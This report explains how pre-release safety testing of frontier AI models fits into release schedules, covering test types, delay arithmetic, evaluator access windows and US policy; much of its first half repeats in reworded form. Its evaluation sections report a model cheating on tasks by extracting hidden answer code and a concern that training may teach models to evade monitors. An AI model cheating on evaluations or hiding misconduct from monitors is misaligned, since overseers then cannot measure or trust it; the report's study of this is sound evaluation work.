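# How to Test Frontier AI Models Without Delaying Their Release

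## What sits between finished training and release

Pre-release tests check whether a frontier AI model could help someone do serious harm or do harm on its own. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers run many of the tests themselves. They also give access to a handful of private groups and to government bodies, chiefly the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department.

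If outside testing begins only after training has finished, it delays the release of a model that the developer could otherwise sell. Several procedures can shorten this delay. How much time each one saves depends on which steps have to happen between the end of training and release, and which of those have to be done in sequence.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer has a large neural network predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents and code, and adjusts the network to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months, and engineers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, along the way. The resulting network has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant, because it only continues whatever text it receives.

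Post-training turns that network into something people can use. Engineers train it further on examples of good answers, and then by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and is adjusted to favor whatever scored well. Much of a model's skill at coding and operating software comes from this stage, as does much of its behavior, including which requests it refuses. Post-training produces a series of further checkpoints, and the developer eventually picks one. The developer therefore partly decides when training ends, and can resume training if a fault turns up late.

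The developer builds safeguards around the chosen checkpoint: filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring that flags abusive accounts, and limits on who may use what. Product work covers the rest, such as servers, prices, documentation and the tools the model may use, like a browser or a code runner. For a tester, the final model should mean the exact version the developer intends to release, with its safeguards and tools. It exists only late in the process, once all these parts are combined.

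### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

A capability test measures the most a model can do at a task, such as finding vulnerabilities in software. Testers bring out the model's full ability with prompts, tools and sometimes extra training, a process called elicitation. Safeguards interfere with this because a refusal hides the ability the tester wants to measure. A capability test therefore needs a model that already has its skills, but doesn't need the filters or the finished product, so it is the best test to start early.

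There is a limit to how early. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warned that a benchmark run on an early-stage model may tell the tester little before fine-tuning. The same document, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), also explains why capability testing can be quick or very slow. Its members use roughly three types of assessment:

- A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe. Much of this runs automatically.
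- A bottleneck assessment checks for a particular skill that experts think stands between an attacker and real damage, such as the laboratory technique that a novice would lack.
- A threat simulation plays through a large part of an attack. Novices might attempt a harmless stand-in for the steps of making a biological weapon, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates.

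For a model well behind the frontier, the relative assessment is usually enough. A model that matches or beats all earlier ones needs the slower types of assessment, which require people. If testers wait for the results of one type before starting the next, the time for each capability test adds to the total, although the Forum notes that developers may run the tests in parallel.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when free to choose, such as deceiving its user or cheating on a task. These tendencies depend heavily on post-training, including its last rounds, so a checkpoint from a month earlier may behave differently from the one that ships. Testers can look for warning signs in early checkpoints, but they need the final network, or one very close to it, for a result that supports release. They usually don't need the filters around it.

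In a safeguard test, testers try to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring, so these must already be in place. For instance, Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where the model acts as an agent, including against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Once the company applied its safeguards, the gap closed in practice. A tester with only the bare model would have reported a decline in robustness that customers would mostly not have experienced. A developer can and should try out new filters on an older model, but can test the new model with all its safeguards only at the end.

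These tests overlap more than their definitions suggest. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks unaided, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published its findings in June 2026. OpenAI supplied both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. METR wanted to measure the model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and this propensity distorted the capability measurement. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, and over 270 hours, far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably, when it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave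 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not treat any of the three estimates as robust.

### The critical path and the release delay

Planners of large projects use the term critical path for the longest chain of steps that must follow one another before the work is complete. Only shortening that chain brings the end forward. Applied to a model release, it gives a simple formula:

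release delay = max(0, day the gating tests end − day the developer is otherwise ready)

Gating tests are those whose results the developer has agreed to wait for before release. They end once the results have been reported and the decision has been made. If they end before the developer is otherwise ready, they don't delay the release, however long they took.

The following example is invented. It counts working days from the end of training and leaves out propensity tests to keep the arithmetic short.

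| Step | Working days | Ends on day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arranging access for the outside testers | 10 | 10 |
| Agreeing on the tests | 10 | 20 |
| Capability tests | 20 | 40 |
| Safeguard tests | 10 | 50 |
| Report and decision | 5 | 55 |
| Developer's own launch work, in parallel | 15 | 15 |

The gating tests end on day 55 and the developer is otherwise ready on day 15, so the delay is 40 working days, or eight weeks. The first 20 days are filled by contracts, accounts, security checks and arguments about method, with no testing.

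There are four ways to cut the 40 days:

- Prepare earlier. If the parties arrange access and agree on the tests while training is still running, the chain falls to 35 days and the delay to 20.
- Test earlier. If the 20 days of capability tests run on a late checkpoint before training ends, that also takes 20 days off. Any time spent checking that the results still hold for the final model goes back on.
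- Overlap steps. Safeguard tests that run alongside the capability tests save 10 days, provided the testers have enough people and the safeguards are ready by day 20.
- Move some testing after a first release. Ten days of capability testing that continue while a small group already uses the model bring that first release 10 days forward. The date for everyone else need not change.

Preparing and testing earlier leaves 10 days of safeguard tests and 5 days for the report. The total of 15 days matches the launch work, so there is no delay, and no test has been dropped. This is the best case, since it assumes that the earlier capability results need no rechecking and that the evaluators, who have queues of their own, are free on the day.

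The formula makes testing appear to cause more delay when the developer does its launch work faster. If that work takes 5 days instead of 15, the release still happens on day 55, but the delay rises from 40 days to 50 because the developer is ready sooner. Anyone judging a process should therefore ask for the release date as well as the delay. The "otherwise ready" day is also usually the developer's own estimate, which outsiders have little means of checking.

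If testers find a real danger and the developer spends three weeks repairing the model, the formula counts those weeks as delay caused by testing. It would be fairer to attribute them to the danger. Better scheduling can remove only the waiting that would have occurred even if every test had gone well.

### What a shorter wait can cost

The easiest way to shorten the path is to test less, and this would count as a success under the formula. Delay therefore needs to be measured alongside assurance, the justified confidence that the model actually released is acceptably safe in the way it is released. Assurance depends on whether the test would detect the danger, whether the result applies to the released model, and whether anyone can still act on it.

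METR's own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was very uncertain, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend when it judged the model not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR also raised the concern that further training may be teaching models to hide misconduct from the systems that monitor them. The usual pre-release tests cannot determine whether this is happening, even with a few more weeks of access to the model. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

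Whether a result applies to the released model depends on what changed after the test. A biology score from a two-week-old checkpoint may still be accurate, but a finding about the model's honesty may not hold after another round of post-training. A finding about a filter no longer applies once the developer replaces the filter.

Finally, who has the power to block a tester's conclusions matters as much as when those conclusions arrive. A warning that arrives the evening before launch is hard to use. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network), a warning after release is too late because the copies can't be recalled. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR said OpenAI did not use this right to change any conclusion, but still asked readers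 not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

The four ways of saving time carry different risks. Testing an early checkpoint makes it less certain that the result applies to the released model. Testing after a first release leaves fewer options for acting on the results. Preparing early may lead the parties to settle on tests for last year's dangers, but it seems to have few other drawbacks. Overlapping steps mostly requires more staff, though some information is lost when testers could have used the results of one test to decide what to look for in the next.

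### How long outside testers have had

Developers do not report access times in any standard way. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the fullest public list. It collects statements from developers' system cards (the technical reports that accompany a release) and from evaluators' own reports. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked the result, so any single figure is worth checking against the original source before relying on it. The table below gives the access times for 2025 and 2026 models, and its last column converts them at five working days to the week.

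| Model and release | Outside tester | Window, as miclchen lists it | Working days, about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | most of the work in one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 15 |
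| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | access 7 days before launch | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | one week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | one week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biological risks) | 8 days, on two pre-release checkpoints | 6 |

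The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is the natural standard for comparison. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. As quoted by miclchen, the Code says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially novel systems. The median window in the table is about five working days, a quarter of that.

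GPT-5 comes closest. METR received a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks (20 working days) before OpenAI released the model on 7 August. The evaluation took three weeks, and METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, which left OpenAI six days to react before the launch.

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, for a launch on 5 February. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. That seems the honest response to a short window. The less visible risk is that a tester runs whatever fits into three days and reports finding nothing alarming.

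These figures do not prove that short windows are the norm, because the table leaves out the many cases where developers never disclosed a duration. Some of the real testing times are probably shorter than the table suggests, since seven days of access need not mean seven days of testing. But *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary written at the time, also complains that outside testers get days, while releases now come a month or two apart. At that pace, a developer that ran the invented example's full chain of 55 working days, or eleven weeks, for every model would have the next model ready before it had cleared the last. I would read the table mainly as evidence that developers have so far kept the delay down by giving outsiders less time.

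## What sits between finished training and release

Pre-release testing checks whether a frontier AI model could help someone do serious harm or do harm on its own. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers run many of the tests themselves. They also give access to government bodies, chiefly the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of the Commerce Department), and to a handful of private groups.

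Outside testing takes time, and if it begins only after training has finished, it delays the release of a model that the developer could otherwise sell. Several procedures can shorten the delay. How much time each one saves depends on which steps must happen between the end of training and release, and which of those must be done in sequence.

### How a developer makes a frontier model

The first stage is pretraining, in which the developer trains a large neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents and code, adjusting the network to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months, and engineers save copies of the network, known as checkpoints, along the way. The resulting model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant, because it just continues whatever text it receives.

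Post-training turns that network into something people can use. Engineers train it further on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Much of a model's skill at coding and operating software comes from this stage, as does much of its behavior, including which requests it refuses. Post-training produces more checkpoints, and the developer eventually picks one. The developer therefore partly decides when training ends, and can reopen that decision after finding a fault late.

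The developer builds safeguards around the chosen checkpoint: filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring that flags abusive accounts, and limits on who may use what. Product work covers the rest, including servers, prices, documentation and the tools the model may use, such as a browser or a code runner. The final model is the exact version, with its safeguards and tools, that the developer intends to release. It exists only late in the process, once all these parts have been combined.

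### Capability, propensity and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as find vulnerabilities in software, when testers try to bring out its full ability. They do this through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and sometimes extra training. Safeguards interfere with this test because a refusal hides the ability being measured. Capability tests are the best candidate for an early start because they need a network that already has its skills, but not the filters or the finished product.

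There is a limit to how early. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warned that a benchmark run on an early-stage model may be uninformative before fine-tuning. The same document, Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), also helps explain why capability testing can be quick or very slow. It describes three common types of assessment:

- A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe. Much of this can run automatically.
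- A bottleneck assessment checks for a particular skill that experts think stands between an attacker and real damage, such as the laboratory technique that a novice would lack.
- A threat simulation plays through a large part of an attack. Novices might attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare their success rates.

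For a model behind the frontier, the relative assessment is usually enough. A model that outperforms all earlier ones may need the slower types of assessment, which require people. If testers wait for the results of one type before starting the next, the time spent on capability tests adds up, although the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may run them in parallel.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it is free to choose, such as whether it deceives its user or cheats on a task. These tendencies depend heavily on post-training, including its last rounds, so a checkpoint from a month earlier may behave differently from the released model. Testers can look for warning signs early, but they need the final network, or one very close to it, to get a result that supports release. They usually don't need the filters around the network.

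A safeguard test is an attempt to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring, so they need to be in place first. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where the model acts as an agent, including against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Once the company applied its safeguards, the gap closed in practice. A tester with only the bare model would have reported a decline that customers would mostly not have experienced. A developer can and should try out a new filter on an older model, but the test of the new model with all its safeguards comes last.

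These kinds of tests are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks unaided, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had supplied both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions. METR was measuring capability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes, far outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The model's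 propensity to cheat had distorted the capability measurement, and METR did not treat any of the three estimates as robust.

### The critical path and the release delay

Planners of large projects use the term critical path for the longest chain of steps that must follow one another before the work is complete. Only shortening that chain brings the end forward. Applied to a model release, it gives a simple formula:

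release delay = max(0, day the gating tests end − day the developer is otherwise ready)

Gating tests are tests whose results the developer has agreed to wait for before release. They count as finished only after the report and the decision. If they finish before the developer is otherwise ready to release, they cause no delay, however long they took.

This invented example counts working days from the end of training and leaves out propensity tests to keep the arithmetic short.

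| Step | Working days | Ends on day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arranging access for the outside testers | 10 | 10 |
| Agreeing on the tests | 10 | 20 |
| Capability tests | 20 | 40 |
| Safeguard tests | 10 | 50 |
| Report and decision | 5 | 55 |
| Developer's own launch work, in parallel | 15 | 15 |

The gating tests end on day 55, but the developer is otherwise ready to release on day 15, so the delay is 40 working days, or eight weeks. No testing happens in the first 20 days, which are taken up by contracts, accounts, security checks and arguments about method.

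There are four ways to cut the 40 days:

- Prepare earlier. If the parties arrange access and agree on the tests while training is still running, the chain falls to 35 days and the delay to 20.
- Test earlier. If the 20 days of capability tests run on a late checkpoint before training ends, that also takes 20 days off. Any time spent checking that the results still hold for the final model goes back on.
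- Overlap steps. Safeguard tests that run alongside the capability tests save 10 days, provided the testers have enough people and the safeguards are ready by day 20.
- Move some testing after a first release. Ten days of capability testing that continue while a small group already uses the model bring that first release 10 days forward. The date for everyone else need not change.

Preparing earlier and testing earlier together leave 10 days of safeguard tests and 5 days for the report. The launch work also takes 15 days, so there is no delay and no tests are cut. This is the best case, since it assumes that the earlier capability results need no rechecking and that the testers, who have queues of other work, are free on the day.

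The formula makes testing appear to cause less delay when the developer's launch work is slow. Suppose the developer cuts that work from 15 days to 5. The release still happens on day 55, but the delay rises from 40 days to 50 because the developer would otherwise have been ready sooner. Anyone judging a process should therefore ask for the release date as well as the delay. The "otherwise ready" day is also usually the developer's own estimate, which outsiders have little means of checking.

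If testers find a real danger and the developer spends three weeks repairing the model, the formula counts those weeks as delay caused by testing. It would be fairer to attribute them to the danger. Better scheduling can remove only the waiting that would have occurred even if every test had gone well.

### What a shorter wait can cost

The easiest way to shorten the path is to test less, and by the formula alone this would count as a success. So we need to measure assurance as well as delay. Assurance is justified confidence that the released model is acceptably safe in the way it is released. It depends on whether the test would detect the danger, whether its result applies to the released model, and whether anyone can still act on that result.

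METR's own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was so uncertain that the organization relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, to judge the model not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR also pointed to the danger that further training may be teaching models to evade the systems that monitor them. The usual kind of pre-release test cannot settle whether this is happening, and a few more weeks with the model would not be enough. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

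Whether a test result applies to the released model depends on what changed after the test. A biology score from a two-week-old checkpoint may still be accurate. A finding about the model's honesty may not hold after another round of post-training, and a finding about a filter no longer applies once the developer replaces that filter.

Acting on a test result requires time and power. A warning the evening before launch is hard to use, and if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the network), a warning after release comes too late because the copies can't be recalled. An outside tester's power can also be limited. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it asked readers not to treat the exercise as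 formal oversight.

Each of the four ways of saving time has a different drawback. Testing an early checkpoint makes it less certain that the result applies to the released model. Testing after a first release limits what can be done about the results. Preparing early seems to have almost no drawbacks, but the parties may settle on tests for dangers that are out of date. Overlapping steps mostly requires more staff, though some tests will also be less well chosen because they start before earlier results can guide them.

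### How long outside testers have had

Developers do not report access times in any standard way. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects statements from developers' system cards (the technical reports that accompany a release) and from evaluators' own reports. Miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked the result, so anyone relying on a single figure should check the original source. The table gives the listed access times for models from 2025 and 2026, with a rough conversion that assumes five working days per week.

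| Model and release | Outside tester | Listed window | Working days, about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | most of the work in one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | access 7 days before launch | 5 at most |
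| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | one week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | one week | 5 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biological risks) | 8 days, on two pre-release checkpoints | 6 |

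The median window in the table is about five working days, a quarter of the minimum in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI of July 2025. The Code, as miclchen quotes it, calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. AEF-1, an evaluation standard from the same year, has the same number for substantially novel systems.

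METR received a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR's access began four weeks (20 working days) before release, and the evaluation took three weeks. OpenAI had six days to react to the preliminary results before launch.

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had little time with Claude Opus 4.6. It received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, for a launch on 5 February. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time. That seems the honest response to a short window. The less visible risk is that a tester runs only the tests that fit into three days and reports finding nothing alarming.

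These figures do not prove that short windows are the norm, because the list leaves out the many cases where developers never disclose a duration. Seven days of access may also include fewer than seven days of testing, so some of the real numbers are probably lower than the table suggests. But *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the same release, makes a similar complaint that models now come a month or two apart and outside testers get only days. The chain in the invented example takes 55 working days, or eleven weeks. At the current pace, a developer that ran it from start to finish for every model would have the next model ready before it had cleared the last. Where the delay has stayed small so far, it is probably partly because outsiders had so little time.

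### The rules in the United States

Federal testing of new models in the United States is voluntary. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for access. The Director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. The order expressly creates no power to require a licence or clearance.

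Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so the American window is about as long as the European one, but 30 days is a maximum and the Code's 20 business days are a minimum. The American window also ends at the release to partners, which may come well before the release to everyone. In the invented example, a full window that opened on the day training ended would delay the partners' release by about six working days, if nothing else delayed it. A developer can reduce that delay by asking about the model's status while it is still under development, which the order allows.

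The length of the review was negotiated. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the remaining gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

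Outsiders cannot judge the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that agencies finished it by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the lack of any public definition of a covered model and the NSA's role in both setting and applying the standard. Because of the secrecy, a developer not involved in the discussions cannot know whether to allow for the 30 days in its schedule.

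Later developments added duties but did little to clarify the timetable. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that each company works with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but that nobody prescribes a single testing method. The companies have since agreed to hire that auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

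Two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill on 10 November that would make review compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a covered model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline. This would cap the delay, but it would also allow models to be released before their evaluation was finished if the NSA had too few staff to meet the deadline.

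The US government has also begun to influence the order in which governments test. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had tested them, according to Enikos' *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek report citing Politico. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. It got no such access to Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. If a developer waits for both governments, testing one after the other adds the sum of their testing times to the critical path, whereas testing at the same time adds only the longer of the two.

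## Arranging access, facilities and cleared staff in advance

The invented example allowed ten working days after training to arrange access, but real negotiations can take much longer. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic announced its first team just under five weeks later. OpenAI took just over nine weeks, although both companies had worked with some of the same evaluators before. This access was deeper than an ordinary pre-release test requires, so the figures indicate the slow end of the range.

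Little of that work depends on the model. A standing access agreement is a contract that sets how outside testers get access to future models, and it is signed before those models are ready. Giving testers access to a new model should then take only a message and new credentials. In the example, this removes ten of the 40 days of delay without shortening any test.

### What the parties can settle before a model exists

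A developer won't hand over an unreleased model without confidentiality terms. These have to define what counts as secret, who on the tester's staff may see it, and what happens to the transcripts afterward. The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes disputes and redactions over this overlap, and says that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. If the parties wait to settle what can be published until a tester has found something, they will probably be arguing about it in the last week before launch, when the developer has the most to lose from publication.

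Publication terms used to be much worse for testers. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots in which METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies. By 2026, METR could publish reviews that drew on non-public material. For its review of a chapter in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where a conclusion depends on non-public evidence.

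A good contract lists the only permitted reasons for redaction, sets a deadline for the developer's reply, and gives the tester the right to tell readers that something is missing.

The parties also need to agree on the level of access, because it determines which tests are possible. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what counts as appropriate. The table lists the main levels.

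| What the tester receives | What it allows | What to prepare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The plain interface that customers use | Safeguard tests on the finished product | Accounts that abuse monitoring won't suspend halfway through |
| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | Capability tests without refusals in the way | A list of approved users and a restricted connection |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working toward an answer | Spotting cheating, or a model's suspicion that it is in a test | Rules for storing and quoting the traces |
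| The weights, or a view of the model's internal activity | Extra training for elicitation, and study of how the model reaches its answers | Usually a room and machines at the developer |
| Training records, monitoring logs and conversations with staff | Judging how the company trains and supervises its models | Redaction rules and a way to arrange interviews |

A contract that promises only "access to the model" may give a tester just the level of access in the top row, which is of little use for measuring dangerous capabilities. A better contract names the level for each kind of test.

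The developer will also want to inspect the tester's computer security, which it can do once and then renew the approval every year. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) gives an idea of what the inspection would cover. METR's staff log in with a phishing-resistant method, mostly from preapproved devices. Requests to a confidential model pass through a private network and need their own authorization, and researchers can read only the transcripts of models they are cleared to see.

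Attackers target even careful testers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for public models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's infrastructure and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident revealed sensitive information, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. If something similar happened during a pre-release test, the developer might cut off access while it investigated. The contract should therefore set out who investigates, how quickly, and what must happen before access is restored.

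A test harness is the software that gives tasks to a model, supplies its tools and scores the result. UK AISI writes its tests in Inspect, an open-source framework that developers can also install, so the two sides can find most faults by running the harness on a model already on sale. Connecting outside testers to the model may cause more problems than the harness. Someone familiar with METR's early work with Anthropic, commenting on the 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, recalled that the company was rebuilding its deployment system at the time, and that keeping a model running for outsiders with proper access control was a lot of trouble. The commenter added that both organizations were growing quickly and kept changing their points of contact.

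The same commenter proposed a rule that once at least ten people at a developer can use a model, at least one person at METR must have access. Nobody would then have to decide for each new model when outside access begins. The rule would need more detail about the level of access, but its trigger is easy to check and comes well before the end of training.

Computing and funding are also easier to arrange early. Long tasks in which a model works as an agent use a lot of computing, and near a launch the tester competes with the developer's own staff for the same chips. A reserved amount of computing per day is more useful than a large credit balance that the tester can't spend in time. Pay for the tester's staff is a separate matter. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes among its conditions that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially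 or operationally. Financial independence is easier for an organization with other funding, such as METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

### Clearances and classified tests

Security clearances need the most lead time. Anyone who handles classified tasks or results in the cyber benchmarking under Executive Order 14409 needs a clearance at the right level and a work-related need to see them. In the United States, a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor each applicant, and investigators then check the applicant's history. The process ordinarily takes months, and at the highest levels it can take most of a year. An application filed on the day training ends would almost certainly come too late for the order's 30-day window. Processing times change with the backlog, so planners should get the current figure for the relevant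 level from the sponsoring agency.

On the government side, everyone who writes the tasks, runs them or reads the transcripts needs a clearance. Fewer people at the developer need one. An engineer who only packages the model and hands it over doesn't, because they never have to see a task. The engineer who keeps the model working inside the classified facility probably does, and so does the researcher who has to understand a failure well enough to repair it. At least one executive with the power to postpone the release should also be cleared, since otherwise the company may receive a warning that no one with that power is allowed to read. Foreign citizens are generally ineligible for clearances, so the developer may not be able to nominate the person who knows the model best.

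Classified tasks also restrict where the test can run. The tester can't send them to the developer's ordinary servers, so either the model moves to a government-approved system or the developer sets up its own approved system. The room, the machines and the people all need approval, and a large model may need more specialized chips than an existing facility has. If the model moves, the developer has to accept that a copy of its most valuable asset is on someone else's hardware.

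The parties can reduce the problem by agreeing on an unclassified format for results. It might include the type of weakness, its severity and whether the developer's safeguards stopped the attack, but no details of the task. Uncleared engineers could then start on a fix the day the weakness is found. They would lack some of the details, so the developer would still need cleared staff.

### What the government agreements provide

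CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026.

The agreements cover evaluation before a model's public release, assessment after deployment, and research. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that had not yet been released. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards (the second row of the table above). The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

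Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. A developer can therefore use one contract and one point of contact to bring in specialists from agencies it would otherwise have to negotiate with separately.

But the announcement doesn't specify a notice period, a minimum length of access or a deadline for CAISI's report. iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, a Reuters story from June, reports that the details of the May agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, so outsiders can't check whether the contracts set any of these terms. Having a contract doesn't seem to have given CAISI much time. More than a year after Anthropic signed, CAISI got only a week with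 each of two Claude Opus models.

UK AISI also depends on voluntary access, but it has published more about how long its work takes. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before its change of name in February 2025, describes a pilot approach in tiers:

- Light testing is automated. The tests take a few days, and the whole process, including quality checks and a report, takes one to two weeks.
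- Standard testing adds manual work, such as new attack strategies and some probing by experts. It takes one to two weeks.
- Elevated testing can include full expert attacks and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. It can take several weeks.

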